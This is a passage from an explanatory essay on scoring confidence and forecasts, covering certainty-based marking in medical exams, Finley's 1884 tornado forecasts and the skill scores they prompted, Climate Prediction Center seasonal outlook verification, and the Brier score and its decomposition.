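Low scorers probably do expect too much, and flat predictions and luck probably account for much of the pattern. It is still unclear whether weak students are also worse at judging themselves. In McGill University's article, Nuhfer himself says that experts misjudge themselves too, though "over a narrower range". Kruger and Dunning claimed a similar but larger difference.

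### Whether accurate estimates help later

The way error scores are calculated also makes it hard to test whether accurate self-judgment helps students learn. Hawrot, Gnambs and Lockl (2025) explain in *The accuracy of performance judgements and academic achievement* that an error score includes the student's own estimate. If the error score predicts later achievement, this may be because confident students do better, not because accuracy helps.

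To avoid this, they entered the estimate and the score into the model separately, along with their squares and their product, instead of calculating an error. They then examined the surface of predicted achievement two years later. If accuracy mattered, this surface would form a ridge along the line where estimate and score are equal, and fall away on both sides.

No such ridge appeared among 5,551 German second-graders or about 4,800 fifth-graders, who estimated their results straight after a mathematics test. Two-thirds of the pupils in each group clearly overestimated themselves. Earlier mathematics skill strongly predicted later skill. Pupils who gave high estimates, accurate or not, did slightly better later, mainly if they were already good at mathematics.

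This doesn't fit easily with Rinne and Mazzocco's finding that children's confidence scores in Grade 5 predicted their gains by Grade 8. But those scores came from judgments about individual items and partly measured knowledge. A single estimate is also a crude measure, especially for the second-graders, who chose among five smiley faces and whose choices correlated only .12 with their results.

### A right total made of wrong items

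The participant in Pournaghdali and colleagues' example estimated the total correctly but was mistaken about the items, and there can be many such mistakes. Suppose a student correctly estimates that she got 14 of 20 questions right. If she has 14 particular answers in mind, at least 8 of them must be right, because only 6 answers are wrong. But the other 6 could all be wrong, and the 6 she doubted could all be right. She would then be mistaken about 12 of the 20 questions, even though her signed and absolute errors would both be zero. If she rechecked the answers she doubted, she would find nothing to correct.

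The two-by-two table shows why. Her estimate is the number of answers she thinks are right (A + B), and her score is the number that are right (A + C), so

signed error = B − C.

False alarms raise the estimate and misses lower it, so the estimate is correct whenever there are equally many of each, whether none or six. If she picked 14 answers at random, about 10 would be right, and she would make about 4 mistakes of each kind.

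Bol and Hacker report that, in research on how well people judge their understanding of a text, accuracy about the total score has shown little or no relation to discrimination between items.

A person can also seem more confident by one kind of judgment than by the other. Hawrot and colleagues note that people usually overestimate themselves less when they judge a whole test than when they judge each item. A student who feels 80% sure of each of 20 answers should expect 16 right, but may well say 14 when asked for the total. The Turkish sixth-graders with the lowest scores showed something like the opposite. Their average confidence in their answers was 2.92 out of 5, well below the high scorers' 3.46, yet they overestimated their total by more than three questions. A teacher who saw only the totals would have missed the doubt they had expressed about individual answers. Asking pupils to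 circle the answers they expect to be right, as well as to write down the total, would take a minute and fill in all four cells.

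## Three confidence levels in marked tests: certainty-based marking

In most of the studies described so far, students were not penalized for misjudging themselves. In 1994, University College London (UCL) began giving medical students practice tests in which they lost marks for misplaced confidence. *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science* (Gardner-Medwin, 1995) describes the scheme, which teachers now usually call certainty-based marking. After each answer, the student chooses confidence level 1, 2 or 3.

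| Confidence level | Marks if the answer is right | Marks if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 |

A blank earns 0. A student who has second thoughts when asked for a confidence level can go back and change the answer, so here a postdictive judgment can affect the answer it is about.

*Certainty-based marking at UCL and Imperial College* (Gardner-Medwin and Curtin, 2006) reports that the scheme started in several physiology departments and spread to other medical subjects. UCL began using it in parts of its medical exams in 2001. The learning platform Moodle now includes it, and *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) scores language models with the same marks. Moodle's *Using certainty-based marking* explains that the levels are numbers because words like "sure" mean different things to different people. Rinne and Mazzocco's label "kind of sure" had this problem.

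### Where the thresholds come from

Suppose a student thinks her answer has a chance *p* of being right. She can expect the following marks:

- level 1: *p*
- level 2: 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2
- level 3: 3*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 9*p* − 6

Level 2 gives a higher expected mark than level 1 when 4*p* − 2 is greater than *p*, which happens when *p* is above two-thirds. Level 3 gives a higher expected mark than level 2 when 9*p* − 6 is greater than 4*p* − 2, which happens when *p* is above four-fifths.

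| Chance of being right | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | **0.5** | 0 | −1.5 |
| 70% | 0.7 | **0.8** | 0.3 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 1.6 | **2.1** |

Both thresholds follow from a rule that holds for any test with penalties. If a blank earns 0, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one costs *w*, a student who answers can expect *p* − *w*(1 − *p*). This is more than 0 when

*p* > *w* ÷ (1 + *w*).

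Many exams use this rule to discourage guessing. *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation* (Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues, 2019) describes a Dutch exam that deducted 1 mark for a wrong answer on a question with two options, 0.5 with three, 0.33 with four and 0.25 with five. The thresholds for answering are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, the same as the chance of a correct blind guess. A blind guesser therefore gains nothing on average, but a student who can rule out even one option gains on average by answering.

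In Gardner-Medwin's scheme, each step up in confidence is a bet of this kind. Moving from level 1 to level 2 earns one more mark if the answer is right and loses two more if it is wrong, so *w* is 2 and the threshold is 2/3. Moving from level 2 to level 3 earns one more or loses four more, so *w* is 4 and the threshold is 4/5. Level 1 carries no penalty, so answering is always better than leaving a blank.

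Students therefore gain marks by admitting doubt, which they never did under the half-credit scheme for children's sums. If Ben chose level 3 for all 20 of his sums, he would get 24 marks out of 60. Ana would get 22 if she chose level 3 for the sums she judged "correct" and level 1 for the other four, but only 6 if she gave the same answers and chose level 3 throughout.

### Penalties that are too small

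Small changes to the marks can remove the incentive to report doubt. Gardner-Medwin, in *Confidence-Based Marking* (2006), criticizes a version with penalties of 1, 2 and 3. Each step up in confidence then adds one mark to both the possible gain and the possible loss, so anyone who is more than 50% sure should choose level 3, and anyone who is less sure should leave a blank. Students who followed their teacher's advice to use the lower levels would be at a disadvantage to bolder classmates.

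Rashidi, Rezaei and Meysamie (2025), in *Comparison of Certainty-Based Marking (CBM) and Number Right Scoring (NRS)*, used penalties of 0, 1 and 2 with second-year medical students in Tehran because they thought the London penalties would make students avoid the top level. With these marks too, both thresholds are 50%, so level 2 is never the best choice.

Rashidi and colleagues marked the exams of 935 students with both certainty-based and plain right-or-wrong marking, on a scale from 0 to 20 with a pass mark of 10. The average was 12.27 with certainty-based marking and 13.09 with right-or-wrong marking. Of the 794 students who passed under right-or-wrong marking, 85 failed under certainty-based marking, while 34 of the 141 who had failed now passed. The researchers suggest that some students who pass ordinary exams may be relying on guesses.

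The published scores fit a conversion in which an average of −2 marks per question becomes 0 and an average of 3 becomes 20. On this conversion, a student who chooses "high" for every question gets the plain mark. Each step down in confidence lowers the score for a right answer and raises the score for a wrong one by the same amount, so both move toward half credit. The 85 students may have guessed, or just been modest about answers they knew.

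### What three levels cannot record

Level 3 covers everything from 80% to complete certainty, so a student who is 82% sure gets the same marks as one who is 99% sure. On a question with four options, Level 1 covers everything from a blind guess, at 25%, to 67% confidence. Gardner-Medwin tried penalties of 1 and 4 for such questions, which moved the thresholds to 50% and 75%. But more than 10,000 answers from inexperienced users suggested their instincts suited the original marks better.

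In *A Continuous Scoring Function for Confidence-Based Marking using Multiple Choice Questions*, Karlsson and Lunander (2025) let students state any confidence from 25% to 100%. A right answer earns the stated probability, so 90% earns 0.90. To encourage honest reporting, the penalty for a wrong answer must rise increasingly steeply with confidence. At a stated confidence of *x*, a small increase in confidence must add *x* ÷ (1 − *x*) times as much to the penalty as it adds to the reward. Substituting this ratio for *w* in the rule above gives a threshold of *x*, so a student does best by stating her true confidence. With four options, a wrong answer loses 0.36 at 60%, 1.45 at 90% and 3.66 at 99%. The penalty would be infinite at 100%, so Karlsson and Lunander set it at 5.

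### How often students are right at each level

Gardner-Medwin's first data came from 107 anonymous, voluntary practice sessions in the seven weeks before an exam. The computer showed 6,950 questions in all, drawn from a bank of 376 true/false items in physiology, and students skipped about 7% of the questions shown.

| Level | Best choice when the chance is | Share of questions | Answers that were right |
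|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50–67% | 26% | 56% |
| 2 | 67–80% | 20% | 71% |
| 3 | 80–100% | 48% | 83% |

The success rate at each level is within the range where that level is the best choice. Gardner-Medwin concludes that the students were well calibrated on average, though in four sessions they were far too confident at level 3.

The ranges are wide, so this is a lenient test. At level 3 the rate is close to the bottom of its range. If students were practically certain of a third of their level 3 answers, and got those right, they got only about 75% of the rest right. They should have chosen level 2 for the rest.

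The students' answers earned about 1.08 marks each. The same answers would have earned roughly 0.73 marks each if the students had always chosen level 1, 0.92 at level 2 and 0.57 at level 3. Always choosing the highest confidence would have lost them nearly half their marks, whereas a child who always presses "correct" does well on the Leuven scale. Still, choosing between levels earned the students only about 0.16 marks more per answer than always choosing level 2, so most of the mark reflects knowledge of physiology.

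### Are the marks more reliable?

*Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) compared certainty marks with plain marks in 17 UCL medical exams, each with 250 to 300 true/false questions and more than 300 students. Reliability was .924 for certainty marks and .887 for plain marks. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an exam with plain marks would need about 55% more questions to be as reliable.

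That gain may not come entirely from better measurement of knowledge. Rahnev's results suggest that general confidence is a stable habit, which would make certainty marks more repeatable even if the habit had nothing to do with knowledge of physiology.

Gardner-Medwin's other comparison mostly avoids this problem. Certainty marks on one half of an exam predicted plain marks on the other half slightly better than plain marks did (correlations of .829 and .814). The gain is roughly what a quarter more questions would give. Among the weakest third of students, for whom passing or failing is most often in doubt, the correlations were .460 for certainty marks and .428 for plain marks. Certainty marks seem to contain some extra information about knowledge, but less than the reliability figures suggest.

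These results come from adjusted marks. If a student's success rate at a confidence level was outside the best range for that level, Gardner-Medwin recalculated the marks as if the student had chosen the right one. This protects students from failing through poor self-judgment, but it removes part of what the scheme is meant to measure.

Certainty marks can change students' ranking with little effect on the average score. Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj (2022), in *The Reliability and Medical Students' Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking*, gave 89 medical students in Ljubljana a 20-question revision test. The average was 79.8% for accuracy alone and 80.4% after a bonus or deduction for certainty, but many students' ranks changed. Another measure of the students' knowledge would be needed to tell which ranking was more accurate.

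### Practice

The evidence that losing marks improves students' self-judgment or later results is weak. Hendriks and colleagues gave 389 first-year students in Nijmegen certainty marks in one of two computer modules and ordinary feedback in the other. Two weeks later, the students did no better on exam questions about the module with certainty marks than on those about the other. But they had used the marks only once, usually while working in pairs, and the exam had only five or six questions on each module.

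*Certainty-Based Self-Assessment in Higher Education* (Remesal, García-Mínguez and colleagues, 2024) followed 258 students in Barcelona through three ten-question tests, set about a month apart and scored with the London marks. Out of a possible 30, women averaged 5.3, 5.4 and 9.7 marks, and men 5.9, 5.2 and 9.8. The students were taking the course at the time, so they may have improved by learning the subject. Only 18% of those who started completed all three tests.

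Students without a previous degree did not improve, and by the third test they were choosing low certainty more often. Remesal and colleagues ask whether these students had lost confidence or were just avoiding negative marks.

Years of study may not improve discrimination either. *False certainty in the acquisition of anatomical and physiotherapeutic knowledge* cites a study that followed medical students over ten semesters, during which their knowledge grew but their discrimination did not.

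### Cautious students

The thresholds apply only to students who want the highest mark on average. A student who is 85% sure can expect 1.65 marks at level 3 and 1.4 at level 2. Level 3 therefore gains her a quarter of a mark on average, but with a 15% risk of losing six marks instead of two. If she dislikes losses, she may sensibly choose level 2, and she will then appear underconfident even though she judged her chances accurately.

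UCL students rated their confidence more cautiously when the marks counted. Gardner-Medwin compared 331 students' practice answers with their exam answers and found that, at every confidence level, they were right more often in the exam. In the 17 exams, the adjustment for underconfidence exceeded 2% on 18% of the papers, while the adjustment for overconfidence exceeded 2% on only 3.1%.

Wu, Vanerum and colleagues (2021), in *Certainty-Based Marking on Multiple-Choice Items*, examined this distortion among 334 physiotherapy students who took six exams. They used a statistical model of ability and difficulty to estimate each student's chance of getting each question right, then compared that chance with the student's reported certainty. Students with a high chance of being right tended to understate their certainty, and those with a low chance tended to overstate it. Wu and colleagues attribute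 this to attitudes to risk. The marking scheme also had small flaws, because its designers had rounded one penalty and capped another. At an 85% chance, for example, two neighboring levels should have given the same expected mark, but the lower one gave 15.30 and the higher one 15.25. Differences this small probably don't explain the pattern.

Karlsson and Lunander found the opposite among 126 statistics students in Örebro, who overstated high confidence and understated low confidence. The students were competing for bonus points awarded by rank, which might encourage boldness, as could a pass mark. Suppose a student under the London marks needs six more marks to pass, has two questions left and is 60% sure of each answer. Answering both honestly at level 1 can earn her at most two marks, but answering both at level 3 gives her a 36% chance of passing.

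### Gender, complexity and fairness

Critics worry that penalties disadvantage women because they assume women avoid risk more than men. Riukula (2023), in *Gender differences in multiple-choice questions and the risk of losing points*, found that women in a Finnish economics course left more questions blank than men with similar earlier results, and lost points as a result. But *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, a field experiment with over 500 students at a Spanish university, found that penalties did not harm women, who outscored men by a wider margin on the part of the exam with penalties. In a simulation on the economics site VoxEU, penalties identified the most able students more precisely and hardly changed the share of men among top scorers.

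Unlike ordinary penalties for wrong answers, certainty marking lets a cautious student choose level 1 instead of leaving a blank. In Gardner-Medwin's first data, women chose level 3 for 31% of questions and men for 58%, but both were about equally accurate at each level. The women had also answered fewer questions correctly, so their caution was mostly justified. Neither the later UCL data nor the Barcelona study showed a significant gender difference. In Örebro, women were more overconfident than men at high confidence levels, although Karlsson and Lunander think this may be because the women in their sample scored lower.

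The scheme also adds work for students. Students in Tehran got 15 extra seconds per question, and some still complained of time pressure. A third of respondents to Hendriks and colleagues' survey did not want to use certainty marks again, while 43% did. In Ljubljana, 78% called the scheme fair, but 40 of the 89 students did not complete both questionnaires. Gardner-Medwin replies that students understand the marks quickly once they try them, and prefers three levels to a five-level scheme whose marks, from −120 to 100, are hard to remember.

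The marks may also put students off because they look low. In *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores*, Gardner-Medwin notes that the average mark, as a percentage of the maximum, is lower than the percentage of right answers. A student with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly can expect an average of 1.2 marks out of 3 per question, or 40%.

The most common worry in Ljubljana was that a student with fewer right answers could get a better grade. Gardner-Medwin considers this fair, because a lucky guess is not knowledge and a firm misconception is worse than admitted ignorance. But a teacher can't tell from a single mark whether a student knows too little or judges her own knowledge badly.

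Karlsson and Lunander try to separate the two. From each student's answers, they estimate how often she is right at each level of stated confidence, then recalculate her total as if her stated confidence had matched those rates. The median student lost about 1.1 marks out of a possible 20 through misjudgment, and one lost nearly 42. But each estimate rests on at most 20 answers, so it is very uncertain for a single student.

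## Weather forecasts counted as hits and misses: tornadoes in 1884 and three-category seasonal outlooks

Weather forecasters also have trouble telling what a score measures, because a forecast can come true because of skill, luck, or weather that rarely changes. They began arguing about how to score hits and misses in 1884, long before psychologists drew up the two-by-two table for word lists.

In the spring of 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, divided the central and eastern United States into 18 districts. Twice a day he forecast whether conditions in each district would favor tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) gives the combined results for March to May.

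| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley published the percentage of correct forecasts. Over the whole season he was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone could have done better by forecasting "no tornado" every time, which would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

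Only 28 of Finley's 100 tornado forecasts came true, so he would have had a higher percentage correct if he had never forecast a tornado. Ben also did well on the share of matches by judging every sum "correct", because most of his sums were correct.

### Gilbert's and Peirce's replies

Gilbert's remedy was to ignore the 2,680 occasions when Finley correctly forecast no tornado. That leaves 123 occasions when Finley forecast a tornado, one occurred, or both. He was right on 28 of them, a score of .228. Someone who never forecasts a tornado scores 0 on this measure. Meteorologists reinvented it in 1949 as the threat score and again in 1975 as the critical success index.

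Gilbert thought this ratio "falls far short of a just measure of success", because it depends on how common the event is. A forecaster who always says "rain" gets .50 in a place where it rains on half the days, and one who always says "tornado" would have got .018 on Finley's occasions. Gilbert therefore subtracted the hits expected by luck. Tornadoes came on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, so 100 warnings issued at random would have caught 1.8 of them on average. Subtracting 1.8 from both the 28 and the 123 gives .216. The correction is small because tornadoes are rare, but it would be large for rain.

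The philosopher Charles Peirce, who was also collecting confidence ratings in the 1880s, replied in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions* (1884). He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some share of the forecasts and that somebody guessing at random had made the rest. The infallible share is the score, and it turns out to equal the hit rate minus the false alarm rate:

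28 ÷ 51 − 72 ÷ 2,752 = .549 − .026 = .523.

So Finley's table is what one would expect if the infallible forecaster had handled 52% of the occasions and the guesser, who said "tornado" about 5.5% of the time, the rest. The score also equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Ben would get 0, and Ana .40 or .43, depending on whether her two "don't know" answers are dropped or counted as "incorrect".

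Always saying "tornado" and always saying "no tornado" both score 0 on Peirce's measure, however rare tornadoes are. But the measure penalizes false alarms too lightly when events are rare. Finley's 72 false alarms were divided by the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, so they lowered his score by only .026. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a web page that applies modern measures to the same data, notes that the score approaches the hit rate when events are rare.

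If Finley had issued 310 more tornado warnings and 10 of them had been correct, only 38 of his 410 warnings would have come true. His Peirce score would still have risen from .523 to .610, while his threat score would have fallen from .228 to .090.

How sure a forecaster should be before issuing a warning depends on the score, and the threshold can be worked out as for certainty marks. Let *p* be the chance of a tornado. Under Peirce's score, one more warning adds *p* ÷ 51 on average and subtracts (1 − *p*) ÷ 2,752, so it raises the score whenever *p* is above 51 ÷ 2,803, the overall frequency of tornadoes. Under the threat score, it adds *p* on average to the numerator of 28 and 1 − *p* to the denominator of 123, so it raises the score when *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is greater than .228.

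| Score | Finley | Always "no tornado" | Always "tornado" | A warning pays if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 96.6% | 98.2% | 1.8% | 50% |
| Threat score | .228 | 0 | .018 | about 19% |
| Threat score corrected for luck | .216 | 0 | 0 | about 19% |
| Peirce's score | .523 | 0 | 0 | 1.8% |

None of these thresholds is based on the harm done by a missed tornado or a needless alarm. Peirce saw the problem and added a formula for the average profit per forecast. Six years later the American writer Nichols argued that a warning is justified at a lower probability when a correct warning is worth more relative to the harm of a false one. A 1.8% threshold might suit people with a storm cellar a few steps away, but it would be absurdly low for a town that has to stop work for each warning.

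The count of tornadoes was also unreliable. Finley accepted a forecast as correct only if the path of a funnel cloud lay clearly inside the district, and he admitted that his 800 or so reporting stations could not cover the territory. Some of his 72 false alarms may have been forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported, or that touched down just over the boundary. His forecasts for June 1885 had a threat score of .21, which rose to .40 when George Curtis also counted tornadoes in neighboring districts.

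### From Doolittle to Heidke

In 1888 the mathematician M. H. Doolittle applied Gilbert's correction for luck to the percentage correct. Someone who issued the same number of warnings at random would have been right 2,655.6 times on average. Finley was right 52.4 times more than that, and a perfect forecaster would have been right 147.4 times more, so Finley's score is 52.4/147.4, or .355. Doolittle thought little of the score and said removing luck from such percentages only made their worthlessness "less apparent". The German meteorologist Heidke proposed the same score in 1926, and it now carries his name. According to Beh's *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, the work that Finley provoked came 15 to 20 years before Galton's and Pearson's important contributions to the statistics of such tables.

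Wladimir Köppen, working in Germany, doubted that any single number could measure the quality of forecasts. He preferred to look at what weather followed each kind of forecast. His example was a set of forecasts for Hamburg in the summer of 1883 that classed temperatures as warm, normal or cold. After month-ahead forecasts of "warm", the weather was warm 17% of the time and cold 50%. After month-ahead forecasts of "cold", it was warm 14% of the time and cold 54%, so the forecasts gave almost no information about the weather to come. Daily forecasts were far better, with warm weather following 77% of the forecasts of "warm" and none of the forecasts of "cold".

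### Below, near or above normal

Long-range forecasts have improved since then but are still very uncertain. Every month the Climate Prediction Center, part of the US National Weather Service, issues outlooks for a series of three-month seasons. For each area it gives the chances that temperature or precipitation will be below, near or above normal. The center sets the boundaries between these categories by splitting the records for 1991 to 2020 into three equal parts, so each category has a one-in-three chance if nothing else is known.

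Where the center sees no reason to favor any category, it forecasts "equal chances" and leaves the area white on the map. In 2012, van den Dool wrote that the center colors an area only if the leading category's probability reaches at least 40% somewhere inside it. He added that forecasters rarely favor "near normal" because predicting it takes very high skill, so in practice they mostly choose between above, below and no opinion.

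The center scores the maps with a version of the Heidke score. It reduces each area's forecast to the likeliest category and counts a hit if that category occurred. With *H* hits in *T* areas, of which luck would give *E* = *T* ÷ 3,

score = 100 × (*H* − *E*) ÷ (*T* − *E*).

A perfect map scores 100, a map with as many hits as expected by chance scores 0, and a map that is wrong everywhere scores −50.

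A white area has no predicted category, so it can be neither a hit nor a miss. *Seasonal Verification Part 2*, an explainer on the US government's climate website, describes the center's two solutions. The first, called the forecast-areas score here, leaves the white areas out. The second, called the whole-map score here, credits each of them with a third of a hit.

Suppose the center names a category in 60 of a map's 90 areas, gets 32 right, and leaves the other 30 areas white. Luck would give 20 hits in the 60 areas, so the forecast-areas score is 100 × (32 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20), or 30. For the whole map, the white areas add 10 hits, making 42, and luck would give 30, so the score is 100 × (42 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30), or 20.

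The 12 hits above luck are the same in both sums, because a white area earns exactly what luck would earn there. Only the divisor grows, from two-thirds of the 60 areas to two-thirds of all 90. Therefore

whole-map score = forecast-areas score × share of the map with a forecast.

Here that is 30 × 60 ÷ 90 = 20. The Climate Prediction Center's *Alaska Seasonal Forecast Verification* uses this shortcut as its formula.

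### What the official maps scored

The table shows the scores for April to June 2026, from the Alaska page and the Climate Prediction Center's *Contiguous U.S. Gridded Seasonal Verifications*. The third column gives the share of hits, calculated from the forecast-areas score.

| Outlook | Forecast-areas score | Hits where a category was named | Share of map with a forecast | Whole-map score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
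| Lower 48 states, temperature | 68.30 | 79% | 83.62% | 57.11 |
| Lower 48 states, precipitation | 21.19 | 47% | 50.86% | 10.78 |
| Alaska, temperature | −23.56 | 18% | 47.11% | −11.1 |
| Alaska, precipitation | 80.89 | 87% | 35.44% | 28.67 |

Alaska's precipitation outlook was the best of the four where it named a category, but it named one on only about a third of the map. Its whole-map score was half that of the temperature outlook for the Lower 48. Alaska's temperature outlook did much worse than chance where it named a category, and including the white areas, where it named none, halved that shortfall.

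One season's score is a poor guide to the next. The Climate Prediction Center's *Contiguous U.S. Gridded Monthly Verifications* give the temperature outlook for March 2026 a forecast-areas score of 95.48, and three months later it was 25.43. Neighboring areas tend to be warm or cold together, so a map with a couple of hundred squares contains far fewer independent forecasts. Averages over many years are more informative. *Regional and Seasonal Improvements in the Skill and Value*, by O'Lenic, Unger and colleagues, gives averages of 22 for temperature and 8.8 for precipitation from 1995 to 2004.

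### Why a third of a hit never pays

The whole-map score never rewards a forecaster for admitting doubt. The chances of the three categories add up to 100%, so the most likely one has a chance of at least a third, and naming it earns at least a third of a hit on average. "Equal chances" earns exactly a third of a hit, so it can only tie, and only when all three chances are equal. Half credit has the same fault when there are two possible outcomes. A forecaster who wants the best whole-map score should color every square, however faint the signal.

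The forecast-areas score instead favors caution. An area with a chance *p* of a hit has an expected score of 100 × (3*p* − 1) ÷ 2, which is 10 for a 40% chance, 25 for a 50% chance and 40 for a 60% chance. If the other colored areas average 25, coloring a 40% area lowers the average, even though the forecast there is better than luck. A forecaster gets the highest expected score by coloring only the surest area and leaving the rest of the country white. *Seasonal Verification Part 2* says in a footnote that leaving out the white areas favors caution and counting them favors risk.

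The government judges the center on the forecast-areas score, averaged over 48 months. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Appendix B*, a list of changed performance measures, shows that the department reworded the temperature measure to narrow its scope to "the regions where predictions are made". In the department's *U.S. Temperature Forecasts Skill 2.0* data, the center scored 32 in one year against a target of 27.

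A score of 27 corresponds to hits in 51% of the colored areas. Under the 40% rule, the center colors many areas where it expects a hit rate below 51%, and each of them makes the target harder to reach. There is no sign that its forecasters have left areas white to protect their average. The share of the map with a forecast rose in 2006, when the center began combining its forecasting tools by an objective method, and it was 84% for temperature in spring 2026.

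### Always forecasting warmth

As the climate warmed, a constant forecast outscored seasonal temperature outlooks, just as one had outscored Finley's tornado forecasts. *Evaluating CPC's Operational Seasonal Temperature Forecasts* (Baxter, 2016) compared the Climate Prediction Center's outlooks from 1995 to 2016 with a constant forecast of "above normal" everywhere. The constant forecast's whole-map score averaged 21.33, and the center's averaged 13.01.

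The center's forecast-areas score over the same years was 24.36, but it covers only the areas where the center forecast something other than "equal chances." The constant forecast had a lower score, but it was scored on the whole country. A fair comparison would score both on the same squares. Baxter, who worked at the center, concluded that its skill came almost entirely from the warming trend, with some help from El Niño in the Northwest. He proposed abolishing "equal chances" for temperature, which would make the center's forecast-areas and whole-country scores identical and remove the reason for leaving weak signals off the map.

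Doolittle's version of the Heidke score always gives a constant forecast 0, because it estimates the hits due to luck from how often each outcome occurred in the period being scored. The center instead assumes that a third of forecasts will be right by luck, which was true of the years used to set the category boundaries. When more than a third of seasons are above normal, a forecaster can score above 0 by always forecasting "above normal."

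In 1889 the American meteorologist H. H. Clayton had argued for using past frequencies, and there is a good case for them. Murphy points out that frequencies taken from the period itself give a forecaster no credit for recognizing that the climate has changed. Someone who forecast warmth everywhere knew something true and useful, but didn't know which seasons or places would be exceptions. A single score can't separate those two kinds of knowledge.

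### Scoring the probabilities themselves

The Heidke score treats a 40% chance of a warm season the same as a 100% chance: both count as a forecast of "above normal", which is either right or wrong. The ranked probability score uses all three probabilities that the center publishes. It also accounts for how far off a forecast was, so it penalizes a forecast of warmth more in a cold season than in a normal one.

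*Seasonal Verification Part 3* scores a forecast of 27% below, 33% near and 40% above normal. The running totals are 27% for "below" and 60% for "below or near". The score is the sum of the squared differences between each total and the outcome, which is 1 if the season fell within that range and 0 if it did not. An above-normal season falls in neither range, so the score is 0.27² + 0.60² = 0.43. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

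The table applies the same sum to every outcome and to two other forecasts. The last row gives the average score a forecaster can expect if the true chances are 27%, 33% and 40%.

| Season turns out | Forecast of 27%, 33%, 40% | "Equal chances" | Certain it will be above normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below normal | 0.69 | 0.56 | 2.00 |
| Near normal | 0.23 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Above normal | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
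| Expected average | 0.437 | 0.446 | 0.870 |

This is a proper scoring rule because the forecaster does best by stating the chances she believes. Exaggerating doubles her expected penalty, whereas the honest and exaggerated forecasts earn the same Heidke score. "Equal chances" is scored like any other forecast, with a probability of one third for each category. With only two categories, the method reduces to the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome.

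The center's skill score compares this result with what "equal chances" would have scored on the same seasons, and zero means no improvement. In the example, the honest forecaster's expected score is 0.437, against 0.446 for equal chances, an improvement of only 2% even though her probabilities are exactly right. This helps explain why the center's temperature outlooks since 1995 averaged only slightly above zero. A low ranked probability skill score may mean that the forecasters are bad at judging their own uncertainty, or just that nobody can predict much about next season.

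Separating the two requires checking the outlooks' calibration. *Seasonal Verification Part 3* finds that from 1995 to 2014, when the center gave above-normal temperatures a 37% chance, they occurred almost half the time. Below-normal temperatures occurred less often than forecast. The forecasters were therefore underconfident about warmth and overconfident about cold. The Heidke score does not reflect such errors unless they change the most likely category.

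## Confidence stated as a percentage: quizzes, study judgments and geopolitical forecasts

The Brier score needs only a stated probability and an outcome, so it works for quiz answers and elections as well as for rain. Suppose a woman says the chance she is right is *f*, a number from 0 to 1. She scores (1 − *f*)² if she is right and *f*² if she is wrong, so at 70% confidence she scores 0.09 or 0.49. Her Brier score is the average over all her answers, and lower is better.

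The rule is proper. If she believes her chance is *p*, the score she can expect from stating *f* is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*²
= (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

A person's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is the sum of two parts. The first is the squared difference between the probability she states and the one she believes, which is zero only when she states what she believes. The second depends only on her belief, so her answer can't change it. If she is 70% sure, she can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%.

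*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposes a score meant not to tempt weather forecasters to hedge or play the system. Brier thought a forecaster who gave only 0% and 100% without the skill to justify it would soon learn that he was "fooling nobody but himself". Brier's score adds the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is double the score used here. In his example, ten forecasts for a period with three rainy occasions scored 0.19, while forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

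Proper scoring rules all reward honest reports of confidence, but they can still differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. Under the Brier score, the penalty for a wrong answer rises from 0.81 at 90% confidence to 0.98 at 99%, while in Karlsson and Lunander's exam marking it more than doubles. The choice of rule can therefore change which of two people scores higher.

### Ana and Ben again

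Ana and Ben gave no percentages, but a researcher can count "correct" as 1, "don't know" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0. Ana then loses 1 point on each of the three wrong answers she judged "correct" and 0.25 on each of her two "don't know" answers, for an average loss of 3.5 ÷ 20, or .175. Ben loses 1 point on each of his four errors, for an average loss of .20. Ana does better on this measure, although they tied at 1.6 on the Leuven scale.

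She is ahead because an uncertain answer loses a quarter of a point, so it earns three-quarters credit instead of half. The change also helps the more careful Ben, who marks ten sums "don't know", including all four he got wrong. His caution lowered his Leuven average but improves his Brier score from .20 to .125.

The result depends on the numbers the researcher assigns, though. Treating "correct" as complete certainty is harsh on a child who only meant "probably". If "correct" counts as 80% and "incorrect" as 20%, Ana scores .151 and Ben .160, and the gap shrinks from .025 to .009.

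### Splitting the score

A single Brier score mixes knowledge with self-knowledge. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, review a way of separating them that the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who later wrote *The Finley Affair*, worked out in 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

- Reliability is the squared gap between each stated percentage and the success rate at that percentage, averaged over all answers. It measures calibration, and lower is better. (It has nothing to do with the reliability of a test.)
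- Resolution is the squared gap between the success rate at each stated percentage and the overall success rate, again averaged over all answers. Higher is better.
- Uncertainty is the overall success rate multiplied by the overall failure rate.

Ana was right on 13 of the 16 sums she judged "correct", 1 of the 2 she marked "don't know" and neither of the 2 she judged "incorrect", for an overall success rate of 70%. The split below again counts "correct" as 1.

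| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | .028 | .040 |
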